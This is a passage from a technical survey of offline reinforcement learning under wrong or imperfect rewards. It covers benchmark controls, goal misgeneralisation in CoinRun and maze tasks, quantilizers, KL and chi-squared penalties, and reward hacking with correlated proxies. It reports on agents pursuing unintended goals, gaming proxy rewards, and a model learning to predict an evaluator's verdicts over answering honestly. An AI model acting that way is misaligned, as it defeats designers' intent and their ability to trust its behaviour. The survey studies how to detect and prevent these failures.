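$$\min_{\Delta r}\; D_f\!\left(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}\right)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\!\left[\tilde r+\Delta r\right]-\alpha\, D_f\!\left(d^{\pi'}\,\|\,d^{\mathcal D}\right)$$

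Here $d^\pi$, $d^E$ and $d^{\mathcal D}$ are the distributions of state-action pairs under the policy, the expert and the dataset, and $D_f$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The inner problem is to find a policy that earns a high corrected reward while staying close to the data. The outer problem is to adjust the correction until this policy visits the same situations as the expert. RGM estimates how expert-like each step in the data is by training a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the others. The procedure needs no new experience from the environment.

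RGM averaged 54.1 with the true reward, 52.0 with the signs of half the rewards reversed, and 41.9 with all of them reversed. The other algorithms averaged between 24.6 and 35.5 with half the rewards reversed. With all of them reversed, RGM was only slightly better than the clones on average, although it had seen an expert episode.

The repair helped most where the data had little bias. On halfcheetah-medium-expert with the reversed reward, RGM scored 78.4, while ATAC scored 41.0 in the larger study. On hopper-medium, which has a strong length bias, RGM scored 54.6 and ATAC scored 91.5. The comparison is rough because ATAC's settings were chosen using the true score and its data contained no falls, but it suggests that the two approaches suit different datasets.

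### Zero rewards for part of the data

Wrong rewards can also be useful when combined with correct ones. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) considered a designer who has correct rewards for a small dataset and none for a much larger one. They gave every step in the larger dataset a reward of zero, the lowest possible in their setup, and trained CQL on both datasets together.

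In their hopper experiments, the small dataset had 10,000 steps and the large one usually a million. The table gives four of the seven combinations they tried:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero for the rest | Zero, selected data | True reward for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
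| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |

Adding expert records with a reward of zero nearly quadrupled the score, and correct rewards for those records would have added almost nothing more. When the labelled data were expert and the rest medium, the extra data lowered the score, but true rewards gave the same result, so the wrong rewards were not the cause. In the last row, the wrong rewards did cause the drop, since the extra data helped with true rewards and did serious harm with zeros.

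The column for selected data gives the scores when Yu and colleagues kept the zero rewards but changed which records the agent learned from. They added an unlabelled step only if its cautiously estimated value was high compared with the values of steps in the labelled data. This raised the score in the last row from 9.9 to 33.2. The selection uses values learned partly from the correct rewards, so a designer without any correct rewards could not use it.

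A more obvious approach is to learn a reward from the labelled steps and use it to label the rest. This did worse. In a navigation task in which a simulated ant crosses a medium-sized maze, training on the labelled data alone scored 17.2, zeros for the rest raised this to 82.7, and a learned reward lowered it to 0. Yu and colleagues explain the difference with a term in their guarantee for the learned policy. Write $\Delta r$ for the true reward minus the label. The loss from wrong labels is then

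$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left[d^{\beta}(s,a)-d^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\Delta r(s,a)$$

where $d^\beta$ is a pair's share of the combined data and $d^\pi$ its share of the learned policy's steps. For pairs that the policy chooses more often than the data, the bracket is negative. A label of zero is never too high, so $\Delta r$ is positive or zero, and these pairs can only reduce the loss. A learned reward can be too high for some pairs, and an agent that maximises it will seek out those pairs. Both factors are then negative, and the loss grows.

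These results concern a milder problem than training on rewards that are all wrong. The agent can still learn what the designer wants from the correctly labelled records. The other records are labelled zero, which rates them no better than the worst record.

### Consequences for benchmarks

Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and measuring the agent's true return. If agents achieve a high true return whatever reward they are trained on, this test is a poor measure of the learned reward's quality.

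Researchers noticed the problem before the survival instinct was named. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) replaced all the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros or with the dataset's average reward and trained four offline algorithms. Shin, Dragan and Brown developed this test further in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* and reported results for one of the four, AWR, on 17 datasets. On hopper-medium, AWR earned a return of 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average and 964 with zeros. In the larger of two mazes, its score fell from 135 with the true reward to 31 with the average and 35 with zeros.

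AWR imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. With zero rewards, no action does better than another, so all the weights are equal and AWR becomes behaviour cloning, as Shin and colleagues show. Its insensitivity to the reward does not come from pessimism. AWR also learned poorly with the true reward, earning less from hopper-expert than from hopper-medium, so some of that insensitivity may simply reflect how little it gained from a correct reward.

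Shin and colleagues kept only the datasets where uninformative rewards substantially hurt performance, which left five. They also built tasks in which the data could not determine the goal. In one, the data showed a cart with a pole attached moving at random, and people's preferences determined whether the agent should balance the pole or spin it in a chosen direction. The pole stayed balanced for 23 of 200 steps in the data, and for 111 after training on a reward learned from comparisons. Agents trained on the same data also learned to spin the pole in either direction, so the difference in behaviour must have come from the learned reward.

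Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control experiment for offline benchmarks in general.

Later work on learning from preferences has changed some of its benchmarks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new datasets, partly because agents trained on wrong rewards can score highly on D4RL. Some of the new data come from the training history of online learners, which is more varied than a finished policy's behaviour. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted these datasets because agents cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. The datasets include a Meta-World task, although Li and colleagues had found that wrong rewards often worked on their own Meta-World data. The bias therefore comes from how the data were collected and marked,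 and the same simulator can produce datasets with or without it.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids the problem by testing mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, with data from agents that explored without a reward. But *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert data. Medium-replay is the better test, at least for the hopper, because ATAC's score on it fell by between a quarter and a half with wrong rewards. On hopper-medium-expert, ATAC scored 104.2 with the true reward and between 90.4 and 106.4 with the wrong ones, so a good score on that dataset is weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate.

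## How a correct reward fails when the data are wrong

A correct reward does not guarantee good behaviour. If two goals earn the same rewards in every training situation, the agent may learn the unintended one. A pessimistic offline learner can also fail because it avoids actions missing from its data, however much true reward they would earn.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration of the first problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents online to play CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Nothing else changes the score, so the reward is correct. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand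 end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one, and so earns little reward. It can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than one that gets stuck.

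The training rewards could not separate the two goals, because on every training level a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given the agent the same points at the same moment as the reward for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier to learn. They also found that the part of the agent that estimates values had learned something different from the part that chooses actions. The estimates were highest near the end wall, with or without a coin there, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

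The 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced a similar failure by changing only episode length. Their agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. Monsters are nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so the agent rarely encounters a situation in which it should stop collecting shields. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroys all the monsters but keeps collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step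 episodes.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. But the problem is general. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation, and applies the result to honesty training. If an evaluator scores the model's answers, the model may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts rather than to answer honestly, even if every verdict during training is correct.

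### Choosing the training levels

The designer can try to prevent this by including situations in which the two goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare these situations can be. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can lose substantial true reward there.

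Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most one point on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average regret is at most α. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, it can produce this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, training may produce this agent if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average return. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and the agent loses more than half a point on each, its average regret will be above 0.45.

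Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to minimise the agent's regret on the worst possible distribution of levels, instead of maximising its average return on a fixed one:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{true}}(\pi';\theta)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

Here θ is a level and Λ is a distribution over levels. In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels on which the current agent falls far short of the best return. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary finds levels with the coin somewhere else, and the agent trains on more of these until it learns to look for the coin. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret on any level. A policy within ε of this ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the one it encounters after training.

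They tested the idea with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. When training levels were drawn at random, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. The strongest method combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of each level's best return, and it succeeded even when the cheese was elsewhere in only one level in 100,000. The share that random sampling needs depends on the task. It was about 1% in another of their mazes, and 2% made a large difference in CoinRun.

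Designers usually cannot calculate the best return exactly and have to estimate it from the agent's own attempts. In a game with keys and chests, the editing adversary did worse than random sampling when it used estimated regret. An adversary also cannot help if there are no distinguishing levels and it cannot create any.

The method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may easily get it wrong there. If the reward is faulty in those levels, high regret identifies where the agent can gain the most *training* reward. The adversary could then concentrate training on exactly the situations where the fault matters.

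Adding the right levels late in training may not be enough either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. They trained most of the agents on one target and then another, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. After training on the second target, the agents still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the targets shared a feature, such as shape, the agents learned to value the second target's colour much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two targets could significantly change an agent's preferences.

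It is also hard to guess which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Bad habits in the data

A pessimistic offline learner's survival instinct keeps it close to how people behaved in the recorded data, including any gender or racial bias they showed. Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset may run against what the user wants, and that training with the right reward would then not lead to the right behaviour. We can call such a bias *negative data bias*. Li and colleagues add that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct it.

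Here is an invented example. Doctors at a clinic rarely refer one group of patients to a specialist, although a referral would help them. Of 2,500 patients in this group, the doctors referred 25. The reward correctly measures how well patients do, and averages 0.8 after a referral and 0.5 without one. If the learner subtracts $3/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, as pessimistic value iteration would with β at 3, the scores are

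$$0.8-\frac{3}{\sqrt{25}}=0.20\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5-\frac{3}{\sqrt{2475}}\approx 0.44$$

The doctors referred 1% of these patients, but the learner will refer none, because the penalty that kept it from copying an expert's rare mistakes also keeps it from copying the doctors' rare good decisions.

To change this by relabelling, the designer would have to raise the reward for a referral above 1.04, well above its true value. With 16 times as many records in the same proportions, the scores would be about 0.65 and 0.48, and the correct reward would be enough. If the doctors had never referred anyone in this group, there would be no referrals to relabel, and the designer would need different data or a less cautious learner. Li and colleagues encourage people who publish datasets to explain how they collected and cleaned them, so that users can judge whether the data are suitable for training.

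### The performance ceiling

Missing actions limit a pessimistic learner even if nobody recorded a bad habit. Write $\Pi_D$ for the set of policies that stay within the support of a dataset $D$. With a correct reward and enough records, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approaches

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_D}J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

and does no better. In the theory of Li and colleagues, this ceiling is as high as possible because they assume that the data cover the best policy. Real data may not.

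Suppose we delete from the thermostat log every record of a comfortable room with the heater off. The learner can still heat a cold room, but once the room is comfortable, the only recorded action is to keep heating, which makes it hot. The learner then turns the heater off, and the room becomes comfortable again. The room is comfortable for half of all steps, while the best policy achieves two thirds. Neither a better reward nor more records of the kinds of step that remain in the log can close this gap. A less pessimistic learner might try turning the heater off when the room is comfortable, but it would be guessing at the result.

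The best policy a learner can get from the training data can perform much better than any episode in it, because the learner can combine good parts of different episodes. To improve on that policy, the designer has to add data covering actions or situations that make a better one possible.

### Broad data with a correct reward

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data before choosing a task. An agent explored a simulated environment for a million steps, for example by seeking out states that were unfamiliar or hard to predict. The researchers then labelled every step with the correct reward for a task and trained an offline learner on the labelled data.

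For a simulated two-legged walker, training on the exploratory data gave 106% better performance than training on the experience of an agent that had been learning to stand, averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping. The learner was TD3, an online algorithm with no safeguard against actions missing from the data. On exploratory data, it usually outperformed the cautious algorithms designed for offline learning. Such varied data made caution less necessary, but a learner without caution presumably has no survival instinct to protect it from a wrong reward.

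More exploration sometimes gave worse results. A simulated robot arm explored so widely that it spent time outside its workspace. Data from random movements, which kept the hand nearer its starting point, worked better.

In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, a later study of factory scheduling, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) found that even random behaviour can be the best training data. Their agent assigns operations to machines one at a time and tries to finish the last job as early as possible. At each step, it loses points equal to the time its choice adds to the schedule. They trained CDQAC, a conservative algorithm, on schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (which repeatedly varies and selects schedules), both of these, or random choices.

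The random schedules took 28.2% longer than the best known ones, but an agent trained on them produced schedules that were only 10.7% longer. The genetic algorithm's schedules were 6.7% longer than the best known ones, but an agent trained on those produced schedules that were 13.1% longer. Across the datasets, performance was closely related to the number of distinct state-action pairs and hardly at all to the quality of the schedules.

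However, the advantage of random data was small. Agents trained on data from both the dispatching rules and the genetic algorithm reached 11.3%, a difference from the random-data result that is within the variation between training runs. IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions during training, did worst on the random data.

In their explanation, van Remmerden and colleagues point to two features of the problem. The reward matches the objective exactly at every step, and all schedules for a problem have the same number of steps, so there is no length bias. They tested the explanation by removing each feature in turn, on smaller problems. The table shows how much longer the agents' schedules were than the best known ones, in per cent:

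| Training data | Correct reward | Proxy reward | Recording stops at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 11.9 | 19.8 | 27.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 17.6 | 38.0 |
| Both | 11.9 | 17.7 | 33.8 |
| Random choices | 11.6 | 20.5 | 39.1 |

The proxy reward deducted one point for every choice that lengthened the schedule, whether by a minute or an hour. With this reward, random data went from giving the best results to giving the worst. The results varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, so the exact order is uncertain, but random data had clearly lost its advantage.

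In the last column, each recording had a 10% chance of stopping at every step. These problems have about 50 operations, so only about one recording in 200 would reach the end. The random stops cut off good and bad schedules alike, and every dataset became much less useful.

### What broad data do to a wrong reward

Li and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a diverse dataset can hurt performance when no good reward is available. The two findings are compatible. A learner that stays within the support must satisfy

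$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_D}J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\;\le\;J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_D}J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A correct reward leads the learner towards the upper limit and a reversed reward leads it towards the lower one. New state-action pairs can only add policies to $\Pi_D$, so they can raise the upper limit and reduce the lower one, but never the reverse. The scheduling study and Yarats et al. mainly tested the upper limit, while Li et al. also tested near the lower one. ATAC's hopper scores show both effects. With the true reward, the more varied medium-replay data gave a higher score than the medium data, and with the reversed reward they gave a lower one.

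New records do not always raise the upper limit. Adding "idle" to the steady-and-rush data, for example, only made a worse policy possible. A designer who doubts the reward should therefore check whether new records make a better policy possible, rather than add them just for variety.

Variety in situations and variety in behaviour have different effects. An offline version of CoinRun could use recordings of expert players who always go straight to the coin, wherever it is. A learner could use these recordings to tell the coin from the end of the level, but they would contain no examples of ignoring the coin. By Li and colleagues' result for data from an optimal policy, a pessimistic learner could learn to behave well from almost any reward. Recordings of random button presses would cover more of the game, but would include many ways to avoid the coin, which a reversed reward would favour.

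A learner trained on such one-sided data sees few mistakes. In the scheduling study, van Remmerden and colleagues argue that poor schedules are useful because they help a conservative learner to distinguish bad actions from actions that are merely missing from the data. Li and colleagues see an advantage in doing without bad examples, because nobody should have to harm patients to teach an agent not to. Whether to include bad examples depends largely on how far the designer trusts the reward, because a learner can learn to avoid a recorded mistake only if the reward for it is low.

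### When the environment changes after training

The guarantees for pessimistic learners assume that actions have the same consequences after training as in the data, and that episodes start in the same kinds of state. If the coin moves, the agent may start in a state its data don't cover and have no way to reach one they do.

A change in the environment can also make helpful data selection harmful. In the thermostat example, we made the reward irrelevant by deleting the records of a cold room with the heater off and of a comfortable room with the heater on. Suppose the agent now moves to a draughtier house, where a comfortable room turns cold at once without heating and stays comfortable with it, so the best policy is to heat all the time. The correct reward is unchanged, and a learner that has it would find this policy from a complete log of the new house. If the designer makes the same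 deletions in the new log, the same learner must turn the heater off whenever the room is comfortable, so the room is comfortable only half the time.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that an agent's ability to adapt to less drastic changes depends less on the amount of pessimism than on whether it is even. They use a two-jointed arm that has to reach a central point. In training, its shoulder is in one of four positions around a circle, a quarter-turn apart. In testing, the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle. The task is the same from every position, apart from the rotation.

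They prove, for idealised networks of unlimited width, that even extreme pessimism need not reduce performance in the new positions, provided the learner lowers its values equally in situations that are equivalent by rotation and the best action's value stays far enough above the others. Milder but uneven pessimism can lead to much worse performance. In offline learning, the unevenness comes from the data. If one shoulder position has many records of an action and another has few, the learner will give the same action different values in the two positions, and may wrongly learn that the position matters.

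In the paper's experiments with finite networks, uniform pessimism gave nearly optimal results in new positions when it was about ten times the highest possible return, but uneven pessimism gave worse results as it increased. The most effective remedy was to train the policy to act consistently in rotated copies of the same state, which requires the designer to know which situations are equivalent. The proofs also assume that the agent already acts optimally in its training positions and that the new positions come from the same distribution, so they do not cover a shift like the one in CoinRun.

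## Optimising an imperfect reward while staying close to a reference policy

A learner that only has to stay within its data can end up making a rare mistake constantly. The learner trained on the expert who idles 1% of the time learned to idle always, because idling had the higher training reward. A clone of the expert would idle only rarely, but it could not improve on the expert. A compromise is to let the learner depart from a *reference policy*, a known policy that the designer trusts, with a penalty that grows with the size of the departure.

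### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, chooses at random from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution. The base distribution $D$ might be the probability that a person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks actions by training reward, keeps the top ones until they make up a share $q$ of the distribution, and picks among them in their original proportions. No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

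$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative and that the training reward leaves out. The expected cost of the quantilizer is then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If $q$ is 0.1 and the average cost under the base distribution is 0.01, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.1. The quantilizer reaches this limit on the expert's log. The expert idles on 1% of steps and loses one point of true reward each time, so its average cost is 0.01 per step. The top-ranked tenth of the log contains all the idle steps and nine times as many steady steps, so the quantilizer idles 10% of the time. Its true return is 9, compared with 9.9 for the expert and 0 for the pessimistic learner.

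The bound is more valuable when the bad action is rare and disastrous. Suppose one action has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution and a harm of 10,000, so the expected harm from the base distribution is again 0.01. If this action has the highest training reward, a maximiser takes it every time. A quantilizer with $q$ at 0.1 takes it once in 100,000 choices. The designer does not need to know which action is disastrous, only that the base distribution's average harm is low.

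*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a guarantee for quantilizers that holds when the true reward is never higher than the training reward, and the training reward overstates it by at most $k$ on average under the base distribution. A quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average training reward minus $k/q$, and for some choice of $q$ no other strategy has a better guarantee.

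The guarantee disappears if the hidden part of the reward has no upper or lower limit. The average over the base distribution could then look acceptable because huge hidden gains on the actions the quantilizer drops offset huge hidden losses on the ones it keeps. Only exact imitation is safe in that case. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, Carey shows that either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

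Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor training rewards. In the hopper task, the training reward was the hopper's average forward lean, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers were trained to imitate only the human-controlled episodes that scored highest on the training reward. They did better than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat an agent trained to imitate all the episodes only on the hopper task, and only with $q$ at 0.01. In a pinball game, the one task where the theory gives a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than the agent trained on all the episodes.

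MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers have a weakness with repeated decisions. In the expert's log, idling leaves the agent where it was, so the costs add up. But if the cost depends on a sequence of five actions, and the quantilizer picks each one from the best tenth of the options at that step, a sequence can become $10^5$ times as likely as before. The bound on a cost of 0.01 then rises to 1,000. Ranking whole plans and drawing one from the best tenth would keep the factor at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to choosing a policy for a Markov decision process, where the hidden cost is an unknown penalty in the reward.

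### The KL penalty

Preference training usually relies on a smoother kind of limit. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before reinforcement learning, and the designer subtracts a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for a prompt $x$ and possible replies $y$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

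It is zero if the two policies agree and infinite if the new policy gives a reply that the reference policy never would. With a training reward $\tilde r$ and a penalty weight λ, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\tilde r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

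where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $\tilde r$ and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes $\lambda\log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

In the expert's log, idling has a training reward of 0.5 and steady has 0. The new policy idles 2.7% of the time with λ at 0.5, 60% with λ at 0.1, and 99.6% with λ at 0.05. The designer therefore has to choose λ well, and the right value depends on how wrong the training reward is.

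A quantilizer multiplies an action's probability by at most $1/q$. The KL penalty sets no such cap, because the multiplier grows exponentially with the reward. A reply that the reference policy gives one time in a million will make up half of the new policy's replies if its reward exceeds that of the others by $\lambda\log 10^6$, or about 1.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

### The reward errors that a penalty guards against

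A KL penalty has the same effect as preparing for the worst reward in a certain class. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out this class exactly. Imagine an adversary who subtracts Δ from the training reward after seeing the policy, subject to a limit for every prompt:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\Delta(x,y)/\lambda} \le 1$$

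The penalised objective equals the policy's average reward after the most damaging change that this limit allows. The proof for a single decision is short. For any allowed Δ,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]}{\lambda} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\lambda}}{\pi}\right] \le \log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta/\lambda} \le 0$$

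The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can take away at most λ times the KL divergence, and it takes away exactly that much by subtracting $\Delta = \lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

The limit allows large reductions only for replies that the reference policy rarely gives. The adversary can reduce the reward of a reply with reference probability $p$ by at most $\lambda\log(1/p)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is about 0.46 for a reply that the reference policy gives 1% of the time and 1.4 for a reply it gives one time in a million. A KL penalty is therefore suitable when the training reward is roughly accurate for common behaviour but may be too high for rare behaviour.

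The expert's log has this kind of error, since the training reward overrates the rare action. The true reward is in the class if λ is above about 0.11. With λ at 0.5, the policy is guaranteed at least 0.01 points of true reward per step, but it earns 0.97. The guarantee is low partly because the training reward gives nothing for steady. Subtracting 0.91 from every true reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, and the reward stays in the class. Applying the guarantee to this lower reward and adding the 0.91 back gives a guarantee of 0.92 points per step.

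Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these classes contain many rewards that differ only by shaping. They keep one reward from each group of equivalent rewards, which does not change the worst case. This gave higher returns in their experiments, and they attribute the improvement to the search for the worst reward no longer moving among equivalent ones.

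The connection between penalties and reward classes goes beyond KL. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved it for a bonus that encourages varied actions, which amounts to a KL penalty for departing from a uniformly random policy. The class in their theorem depends on the policy. For a policy π that gives every action some probability, it contains every reward $r'$ for which

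$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \log\int e^{\tilde r(s_t,a)-r'(s_t,a)}\,da\right] \le \epsilon$$

for some positive constant ε. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the idea to any convex penalty. They also showed that the policy which solves the penalised problem is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward.

These results give a lower bound on the policy's return for each reward in the class, but they don't guarantee that its regret is small. A higher penalty enlarges the class and lowers the bound.

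### Correlated proxies

It is hard to check whether every error in a reward falls within such a limit. *Correlated Proxies* instead assumes that the training reward tracks the true one under ordinary behaviour, which is closer to how designers choose rewards. A training reward is a *ρ-correlated proxy* if it has correlation ρ > 0 with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The theory gives no protection against reversed rewards, because their correlation is −1 and the definition requires a positive one.

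The paper measures the distance from the base policy by the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies' *occupancies*, the shares $d^\pi(s,a)$ of discounted steps that they spend on each pair:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(d^\pi(s,a)-d^{\text{base}}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the base policy in average reward per discounted step. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy that visits only pairs the base policy also visits, the theorem states that

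$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

We can derive this by splitting the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward, plus an error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The error averages zero under the base policy. Under the new policy, its average is at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

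Suppose ρ is 0.8 and a policy improves the proxy by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward has risen by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.125 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem leads to a new objective, the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A more accurate proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty. To set λ this way, the designer has to estimate ρ, which requires someone to judge the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour.

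This penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it compares occupancies, whereas the usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, but they differ once a model uses tools or holds a conversation over several turns.

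Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. If a policy raises the probability of an action from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100.

The experiments covered five tasks. Three are the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. The fourth is a chatbot, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The last is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but also earns training reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The agents learned by acting in the environment, not from a fixed dataset. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

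| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
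| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. Penalties on actions made no real difference in the pandemic and insulin tasks, whereas the occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in all four simulations. It recovered most of the possible gain in the insulin task but only about a tenth in the pandemic task. The case for χ² over KL is weaker, because their chatbot results differ by less than the variation between runs and the best pandemic score, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited.

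The table shows each method's results with whichever of several penalty weights scored best on the true reward, so it has the same limitation as the tuned experiments on wrong rewards.

### Heavy-tailed errors

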